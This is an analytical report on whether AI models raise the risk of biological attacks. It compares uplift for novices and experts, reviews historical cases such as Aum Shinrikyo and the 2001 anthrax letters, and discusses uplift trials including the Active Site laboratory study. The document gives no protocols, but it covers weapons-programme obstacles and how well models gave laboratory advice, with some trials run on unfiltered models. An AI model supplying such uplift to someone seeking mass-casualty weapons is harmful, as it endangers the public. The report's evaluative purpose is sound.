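The early-warning argument depends on experts benefiting before novices do, which is plausible but not guaranteed. Experts start closer to success, so they may reach a dangerous level first even if a model helps them only a little. This doesn't mean they gain more from the model than novices do, or that they gain anything from an early one. A model as good as a patient tutor could teach a beginner a lot but a specialist nothing new. If the specialist lacks materials or a motive, better answers won't supply them.

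Zhang and colleagues' novices with AI scored higher on tests than experts who had only the internet. Because those experts did not have AI, the comparison cannot show which group would have gained more from it or benefited earlier. Answering test questions well is also only one of the steps toward causing harm.

Cybersecurity offers a partial comparison. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) built nine models of different kinds of attack, using the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Across the nine models, neither less skilled nor more skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI, and no single factor explained most of the increase in risk. The estimates are tentative, and computer attacks don't require laboratory skill, but the results are a reason to doubt that "experts first" holds as a general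 rule.

The order also depends on whether both groups are attempting the same thing. AI can add little for experts who can already make a known weapon, so most of the gain may go to less skilled people. For a novel weapon, experts may need a much more capable model than any that exists, which would explain why OpenAI and Anthropic treat their leading models as above the novice threshold but below the expert one. Expert uplift can give an early warning about a task that both groups currently find difficult, but a threshold for novel weapons can't do this for known ones, because a model may cross it years after novices have become dangerous.

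### What the formula leaves out

In the five terms, AI changes only the chance of success, but it may also change who tries. The blogger jefftk, in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, expects more kinds of people to attempt an attack as the knowledge, talent and resources needed for one fall. Righetti allows for this by doubling intent among graduates and others. For STEM graduates, doubled intent and an elevenfold rise in the chance of success make an attack 22 times as likely, whereas the simple formula would make it only 11 times as likely.

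AI can also change how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose an expert has a 20% chance of success with or without AI, but uses AI to aim for something four times as deadly. The formula gives no added risk because the chance of success hasn't changed, even though the expected harm has quadrupled. Subtracting the total risk without AI from the total risk with it corrects this. That calculation requires more guesses, but they are unavoidable in a policy concerned with novel weapons.

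For teams, the comparison should count groups rather than individuals, because members pool their skills and a model might add to the risk by supplying the one skill a group lacks. Righetti's limit of five people excludes larger organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s.

State programmes fit even less well, because governments decide whether to have them and then hire the experts. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson. They argue that a preoccupation with the "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". This criticism applies to most of the calculations above.

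Intent may also come in waves. Amodei notes that mass murderers tend to copy one another's methods, and that serial killing was more common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings in later decades. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. An average of one in a million could therefore combine long quiet periods with a few very bad years. But COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State, so a dramatic example need not start a wave.

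Several terms may rise together. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how wars that do not directly involve great powers could affect catastrophic terrorism. One route is that AI helps people coordinate, which the paper rates, with low confidence, as a realistic possibility for raising attempts, success and severity together. When terms rise together, multiplying their averages underestimates the risk. For example, an ordinary year might have one attempt with a 1% chance of success, and a bad year three attempts with a 3% chance each. If the two kinds of year are equally common, the average number of successes is 0.05 a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives 0.04.

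### Accidents

Accidents need a separate calculation because they require no intent. Their expected harm depends on how much hazardous work people do, the chance of an accident per unit of work, the harm if one happens, and the share that safety measures fail to contain. In the first example, the expected number of people with intent among the 200,000 biologists was only 0.2, but any of the biologists who worked with dangerous pathogens could have an accident. If AI doubled the amount of such work and nothing else changed, the expected number of accidents would double.

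GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase both the volume of biological work and the number of people attempting it. It raises particular concern about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who work with dangerous materials at the edge of normal safety arrangements but mean no harm. It notes that accidents happen in illicit weapons programmes as well as legitimate research. Most laboratory accidents have limited consequences, whereas deliberate misuse is rarer but often more severe.

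*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes about 5% of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a substantial fraction of humanity to accidents by well-meaning scientists. This estimate sets aside AI systems acting on their own. The post argues that ordinary research rarely combines the many harmful traits such a catastrophe would need. Its exception is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which some scientists had hoped to create for legitimate reasons. The post attributes most of the risk to malicious people outside governments. Within the risk from state weapons programmes, it attributes more than 80% to accidental or unauthorised release. The author warns against taking these estimates too literally.

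The risk of accidents is a reason to give somewhat more weight to experts, and to newcomers who use AI to take on work beyond their experience. Blocking malicious requests would do little to prevent accidents by either group. GovAI instead proposes that companies require proof of biosafety standards before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological capabilities.

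## Who has attempted biological attacks and what held them back

Past attempts are the only direct evidence on how many people try to carry out biological attacks and how often they succeed, and there are few of them. The table lists five cases, two of them state programmes, that allow some comparison by training.

| Case | Training | Resources and access | Outcome | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
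| Rajneeshees, 1984 | A nurse and other commune members | A wealthy commune; legitimate access through its clinic | 751 ill, none dead | None for the local outbreak they wanted |
| Aum Shinrikyo, early 1990s | A virologist, a medical doctor | Millions of dollars; probably never obtained harmful strains | No known victims of its biological attacks | Lack of relevant experience, haste, fear of the police |
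| Anthrax letters, 2001 | A leading anthrax specialist, if the FBI is right | A US Army laboratory; authorised access | 5 dead, 17 ill | None evident at the scale attempted |
| Soviet Union, 1920s to 1992 | Scientists within a workforce of more than 60,000 | State funding and access | Large stockpiles and tested weapons | Secrecy, fragmentation, political interference |
| Iraq, 1980s to 1991 | Some Western-trained scientists, many staff chosen for loyalty | State funding and access | Agents produced; whether the weapons worked is doubtful | Thin expertise, fear, interruptions |

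### Attacks by groups and individuals

The Rajneeshees were followers of an Indian guru who had built a commune in Oregon. In 1984 some of them caused an outbreak of salmonella food poisoning in a nearby town, hoping to keep residents from voting in a county election. They had little laboratory training, but they only wanted to make people ill for a few days, which didn't require much. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, left the case out of her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. In a discussion of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), she explained that she did so because the group had used a crude contaminant meant for local effect rather than a mass-casualty weapon.

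Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause mass death. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons. It repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without harming anyone. Several members accidentally exposed themselves to the cult's material and did not get sick.

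The man in charge of Aum Shinrikyo's biological work had studied veterinary medicine and gone on to doctoral studies in virology. This only partly prepared him, because the cult was working with bacteria, not viruses. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed senior members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). At the report's launch, he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's chemists did make sarin, the nerve agent it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

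Bleek thinks that Aum most likely never obtained a harmful strain of either organism. It had avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that the authorities would trace an attack back to it. Even if it had obtained a harmful strain, its other weaknesses would probably have stopped it at a later stage. The cult also lost time after police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990. Wrongly expecting a raid, members dismantled their weapons facilities, and the biological work did not resume until 1992. It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the difficulty of the task, because the cult was also impatient and careless. Bleek warns that a later group might be less inept.

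In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, had done it alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. He had authorised access to the material and, in the department's view, was one of very few researchers in the country who could have prepared it. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

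The Justice Department thought Ivins's motive came partly from his work. His vaccine programme was in trouble, and the attacks revived it. He also had serious psychological problems. If the department was right, his case complicates Amodei's argument that people with the skill to do great harm usually have careers they don't want to lose, because a threatened career may itself be a motive.

The scientific evidence against Ivins was weaker than the department's summary made it seem. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that genetic tests were consistent with the spores having come from a flask that Ivins kept but did not prove it. The link was "not as conclusive as stated". The committee took no view on his guilt. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in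 2001 Mailings* (2011), it did not assess the rest of the criminal case, such as his unexplained late nights in the laboratory, and its members did not see classified material.

The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the attack had required. The department had ruled out other people with access partly because it believed they lacked the ability, so the case is poor independent evidence that only an expert could have sent the letters. Before settling on Ivins, investigators had suspected Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the same laboratory, whom they later cleared.

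If Ivins was responsible, one specialist with authorised access did more harm with biological agents than a rich cult whose chief scientist had specialised in the wrong branch of biology. Restricting outsiders' access to dangerous biological materials would not have stopped him, and the US government later tightened its checks on the people who handle them.

### Two state programmes

The Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest ever. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the report of the Fink committee, says the programme involved more than 60,000 people by the early 1990s and had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax spores. Much of this work was done in secret after 1972, when the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed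 dozens of people.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the Soviet programme achieved little for its size. By her account, by the 1960s it was only about as advanced as the American programme, despite starting 20 years earlier. It expanded enormously in its last two decades but still produced no weapon based on a genetically engineered agent.

Iraq began with a reasonably strong scientific base. It relied heavily on published research and sent some of its brightest graduate students to Western universities, according to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* in Issues in Science and Technology. But the regime wanted loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party in its biological weapons programme and soon pushed out many of the professional scientists. Those who remained worked under the threat of violence. Iraq later told United Nations inspectors that it had filled bombs and missile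 warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that it never had a working weapon.

### Why trained people struggled

Kathleen Vogel, now at Arizona State University, has long criticised threat assessments that concentrate on technology and neglect the people who have to make it work. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, she writes that tacit knowledge mattered in the past weapons programmes of both states and other groups. She considers AI's contribution to biological weapons a possible but distant concern.

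Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* that even a programme with the right information and expertise could fail. One of her main examples is a transfer within the Soviet programme, which she describes again in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive instructions to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon until some of the original scientists came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years. The whole transfer took five years, and the result differed from the original.

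The people at Stepnogorsk had written instructions and state support, so a lack of information in the ordinary sense can't explain the delay. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains the delay by arguing that some knowledge belongs to a team. Members develop this knowledge by working together, none of them has all of it, and much of it is lost when they separate. Other civilian and military projects have the same problem. In the early 2000s the United States had trouble reproducing a material for its nuclear warheads, partly because people who knew how to make it had retired.

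On this view, organisation and continuity matter as much as individual skill. A secret programme has to keep its teams apart and tends to choose staff for loyalty. Soviet managers' insistence on correct procedure led some scientists to fake results. Interruptions do further damage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the prospect of an inspection or a police raid has led programmes to stop work, move equipment or destroy stocks, as Aum did in 1990.

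Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reviewers accepted most of her argument but doubted how far it should reassure anyone. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, complained that the book never clearly defined success. He suggested that causing mass death might be easier than making a battlefield weapon, which has to be predictable and safe for the army using it. The Sverdlovsk leak, he wrote, might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she counted as successes only weapons that could cause mass casualties when delivered, and that Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still under development. Her reply settles what she meant by success, but a government worried about mass death would still have to take a near miss of that size into account.

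Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, pointed out that the Soviet programme was too badly run to be a good test of what genetic engineering could do. Her other cases have the same problem, because they don't show how a well-organised programme would have fared. She argues that secrecy itself tends to make programmes badly organised. That is plausible for an institution with thousands of staff, but less obviously true of three colleagues who already work well together.

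### SecureBio's case against the barrier

In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, with four colleagues, challenged the tacit-knowledge argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object to treating every kind of practical skill as one obstacle, and rank laboratory skills by how long people take to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it. Carrying out a whole procedure and recognising common mistakes take weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement of this last kind is a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it.

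Evidence cited to show that the basic skills are within reach includes the about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems, and teenagers who have edited bacteria at home.

These examples are good evidence that many people can learn laboratory work, but weaker evidence that they could make weapons. Students usually have teachers, ordinary suppliers and no reason to hide, while Aum had nobody experienced to ask, avoided legitimate suppliers and feared the police. The argument also depends on basic skills being enough for the simplest route, which SecureBio could hardly prove in public without describing the route. Someone with a biology degree is already partly trained, so the largest of these figures is better evidence of how many partly trained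 people there are than of what a complete beginner could do.

SecureBio and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are partly discussing different tasks. SecureBio's article is about producing a pathogen in a laboratory, while her work covers the whole process up to a weapon that can be stored and delivered. Both accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about how much of it an attacker needs, which depends on the attacker's aim. State programmes mostly wanted weapons that an army could control, so their difficulties may not apply to an attacker who doesn't care about control. Counting biology graduates doesn't resolve the disagreement either, though laboratory trials such as Hong and colleagues' can at least measure how far beginners get with the basic skills.

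The dispute over tacit knowledge affects how much weight to give novices and experts. Like Hong and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects trained people to make better use of an AI model's advice, though she says they would still have to test it in the laboratory. If she is right, tacit knowledge is a reason to give expert uplift more weight. But beginners have less to learn than policymakers assume if SecureBio is right, and a model that helped them learn it could help far more people.

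### What the record can say about intent

Few people seem to have tried to cause mass death with biology. After Aum's attacks and the anthrax letters, several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years (*A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, 2019). No biological attack on that scale followed. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), Adalja wrote that audiences at his talks almost always asked why nobody had carried out a large attack if such weapons were easy to make. He had never been satisfied with his own answer, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book persuaded him that bioweapons were harder to make than the usual account suggests.

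Lack of interest, as well as difficulty, could explain why biological attacks are rare. Philip Egert, another of her reviewers, noted that terrorists can get quicker and more certain results with explosives. There would be few attacks if many people wanted biological weapons but couldn't make them, and also if hardly anyone wanted them. The two situations call for different policies, because AI could add much more risk in the first.

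There are also too few cases to estimate intent by counting. Suppose Ivins was the only person with a biology PhD to attempt an attack outside a state programme in the past 40 years. Using Righetti's figure of 150,000 such people with laboratory training and enough money, that is one attempt in 6 million person-years, or about 0.17 per million people a year. This is close to the 0.3 Righetti assumed, but a single event is statistically compatible with any rate from about 0.004 to 0.9, and if the FBI was wrong about Ivins, the true count may be zero. Righetti's figure also describes attempts to start an epidemic. The letters were not such an attempt, and two of them told the recipients to take penicillin.

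Intent also seems to depend on how easy people think a biological attack would be. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote of biological weapons that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how simple they were to produce. After his own failures, Asahara speculated that American warnings were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. If people come to believe that AI has made such attacks easy, more may try, whether or not it has.

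The known cases are also a selected sample. Health officials did not at first recognise the Rajneeshee outbreak as deliberate, and the truth came out only about a year later, as the commune was falling apart. Japanese police collected samples after neighbours complained about a smell from an Aum building, but did not test them until after the subway attack. The Soviet Union hid its programme for two decades. Failures that nobody noticed are probably missing from the record, which would make attempts look rarer and success more likely than they are. Other plots end before anyone can tell whether they would have worked, as when a member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, tried to obtain plague bacteria in 1995. Intelligence agencies may know of more cases. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* notes that the people who understand these risks best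 mostly work in laboratories, government or national security, and do not write about them publicly.

None of these people had today's AI models, which could have helped some of them much more than others. Aum's virologist lacked knowledge that a bacteriologist would have had, and a model might have supplied some of it. The staff at Stepnogorsk already had detailed instructions and still needed colleagues to help them in person. A model could have answered technical questions for Iraq's scientists, but they would still have feared their own government.

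## What trials show about AI help for novices

Trials can show how much an AI model raises a novice's chance of success, which past attacks can't. The results of the two main public trials seem to conflict. Novices with AI did little better than novices without it in a laboratory, but much better on computer-based tests.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial for Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, their 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Of these participants, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using chatbots.

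The five tasks modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so completing them did not produce anything dangerous. Participants had a stocked laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out what to do and which supplies to request, and could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group had produced them.

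The team decided in advance to judge the trial by the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three.

| Completed | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% |
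| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others, a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding people who dropped out undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, and testing several tasks may produce one significant result by chance. People with AI also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

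Although participants sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, both groups named YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group's belief that the models were helping also fell between the second and eighth weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may teach skills such as judging the health of cells better than text can. Participants who used the models more were not detectably more successful at growing cells, but those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit.

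### What the null result can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, doubling a novice's odds of success would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

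The trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. Righetti's scenario, in which STEM graduates account for most of the added risk, assumes a gain of 10 points. Models from mid-2025 therefore probably didn't help these participants as much as Righetti's hypothetical future models would help graduates. But the interval allows almost seven extra successes per hundred people, which would double the success rate of people working without AI.

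The team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. In this model, the success rate on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. The best single guess is a modest benefit, though the team chose this analysis after the main one had proved uninformative.

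The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of them into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group. These 21 results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. But they include progress that a count of completed tasks can miss, since that count doesn't distinguish a person who fails at the last step from one who never starts. Whether the extra progress matters depends on whether people who got further would have finished with more time, which an eight-week trial can't show.

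Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is tentative, but virologists may have forgotten how hard their everyday work is for a beginner.

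The result lowered forecasters' median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters thus expected a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success to roughly double the risk of an outbreak. That seems reasonable, because novices' laboratory skill affects only part of that risk.

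### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming exercises. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% with AI help, and the overall odds ratio was 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That interval makes chance a poor explanation for the rise, even though only ten people answered the written questions.

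Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology problems, their average score rose from 5% to 28%, and on a test about human pathogens, it rose from 10% to 41%. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the most relevant scientific paper for that exercise, and they suspect that this left less for AI to contribute. If so, much of the benefit on the other sets may have come from AI helping people find the right information. However, a mistake in the instructions makes the exercise's results harder to interpret.

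Novices with AI scored lower than experts on only one of the four tests with expert scores, the molecular biology test (25% versus 33%). They scored higher than experts on the virology test (28% versus 22%) and the pathogen test (41% versus 31%). These three tests are very hard, since even the experts got most of the questions wrong.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, almost twice the assisted novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a broader test of biology research skills, it scored 61% and assisted novices scored 42%. Many participants would have done better by copying the best model's answer. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions across many subjects, on which assisted novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. However, a few participants had found some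 of that test's questions online, which may have helped them.

Assisted novices were also bad at judging when they were right. When they said they were completely confident, they scored about 45% on average. Someone who relied on such answers in a project might not know which ones to distrust until something failed.

Nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because participants may have met obstacles they didn't mention, and some of the questions may not have been the kind that safeguards should block. The companies have also strengthened their biology filters since mid-2025, so the figure may not describe current models.

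### Why the two results differ

The studies seem to disagree partly because they express their results differently. The laboratory trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so the comparable figure from the computer study is 3.4, not 4.16. The computer study's overall gain of 12 percentage points is slightly smaller than the 13.6 points Hong and colleagues found for growing cells. Novices grew cells fairly well without AI, so a similar gain in points produced a much smaller ratio.

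The age of the models doesn't explain the gap, because both studies used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The participants' background doesn't explain it either, since people in the laboratory trial generally had more scientific training than those who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions.

The tasks themselves probably explain more. In the computer study, each correct answer counted on its own. To succeed on the main measure in the laboratory, a person had to complete three long tasks, and an unsteady hand, a contaminated sample or a mistake in the plan could ruin any of them. A model can correct a plan if someone asks, but it can't carry out the physical steps.

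Experts wrote many of the computer tests in precise technical language, so a novice could give a model the question unchanged. In the laboratory, novices knew only the goal and had to work out what to ask.

A medical study suggests that this problem can be large even when the task requires no manual skill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of invented medical cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a control group. The obstacle was the conversation between person and model. Part of the gap between computer tests and laboratory results may have the same cause, and that part could shrink as people get used to AI or as models get better at finding out what a user needs.

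### How often the 2025 models gave wrong advice

Many readers took the laboratory result as evidence that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, tested that interpretation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They report that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice. Their analysis focused on a planning step in the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer, where a good model should have been most useful.

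From the notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had begun their final attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of these, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting past this step, which gave a rate of 21% and made it look as if most had failed for lack of practical skill. The 29 were probably more capable than the people who planned badly, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice.

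On the generous assumptions that all 60 people who got as far as requesting supplies had received correct advice and that 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the DNA task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That would have been substantial uplift on this task, but few people would have completed the whole core sequence even then, because only 18% of the AI group produced the virus.

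Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they answer badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, since asking good questions is one of the things they find hardest. But correct advice on an old transcript does not show that a model would help novices in a laboratory.

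The reanalysis supports part of the argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia and colleagues, which shares an author with the reanalysis. Some of what looked like a lack of practical skill was bad information, which better models can correct. But the reanalysis does not show that practical skill is unimportant, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA task still failed.

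### What would change the estimate

Newer models are the most obvious reason to expect a larger effect. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were failures that newer models no longer make. In biology, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. If novices did not benefit in 2025 largely because models gave them wrong advice, a repeat with current models should find more uplift.

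After learning the 2025 result, forecasters expected only a small improvement. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, barely more than the internet group managed, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They made these predictions before the reanalysis, so the figures may prove too low.

A determined attacker might also try harder than a paid volunteer. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study, and did not let them study the tasks between sessions. Sixteen per cent left early or missed too many sessions. An attacker could read at night and carry on for a year, though few would persist that long. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. These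 omissions mean the trial's success rates probably overstate what most novices could do in practice, but they don't show whether AI would help more or less under real conditions.

The effect of help from other people is harder to predict. The team blocked email and messaging and did not let participants post on forums, so neither group could ask a person for advice. Beginners can normally take a course or ask a friend who works in a laboratory, which would raise success in both groups and might leave less for AI to add. But a would-be attacker may be afraid to ask anyone, as Aum Shinrikyo was afraid to use legitimate suppliers, and could use a model in place of a teacher. The trial resembles the attacker's situation, which should have favoured AI, so the small effect it found is somewhat more reassuring.

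Automation could reduce the need for practical skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built, stocked and repaired it. Its developers did not measure how much it would help a novice, so it is a reason to repeat the trials with such equipment but is not yet evidence of uplift.

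A little training in biology might make more difference than any of these changes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in the subject may gain more from AI help than novices do. A trial that includes only beginners can't test this.

More recent trials have not yet answered these questions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices planned a hazardous project on paper, using either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. On a 14-item rubric, people with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 and people with Beam 0.4, although one unusual result affected the comparison. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group using only the internet and nobody did any laboratory work. It provides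 better evidence on whether releasing Beam would add to what people could already get from another model, which was the question the company set out to answer.

Laboratory trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. By then, the companies had released newer models. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), argues that policy needs more studies of this depth even though they often don't fit commercial release schedules. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

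## What trials show about AI help for experts

AI may add to expertise, so that the most skilled people gain most, or replace it, so that less skilled people catch up. Suppose that without AI, a specialist's research plan would score 70 out of 100 and a generalist's 40. If AI raises the scores to 90 and 50, it has added to expertise, because the gap has grown from 30 points to 40. If it raises them to 80 and 78, it has largely replaced expertise, because the gap has shrunk to 2. The specialist gains in both cases, but the generalist gains 10 points in the first and 38 in the second.

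If AI replaces expertise, the number of people who could attempt a novel weapon may grow from a few world-leading specialists to many thousands of scientists with relevant doctorates. If it instead adds to the specialists' own expertise, the number stays about the same but those few people become more dangerous. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons is designed to cover the first case, not the second.

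OpenAI published an early test in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave some people in each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Scores rose slightly with AI, and somewhat more for the experts than the students, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 is so far behind current models that the result is only of historical interest.

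Much of the public evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic, which has run exercises with trained scientists before several of its major releases. Participants generally used versions of the models without the usual safeguards and produced written plans, which nobody tested in a laboratory.

### Protocols and attack plans

For the release of Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Each had 16 hours. The grading rubric had 96 points and included 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

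People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, and people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet-only group. But even the best protocol contained two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. A competent scientist might have caught some of the mistakes while doing the work.

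The groups were small, so their averages are uncertain. In an earlier trial, ten people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the group with its successor, Opus 4.6. The earlier group may have done better because it could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The difference may also be due to chance, since each group had only ten people.

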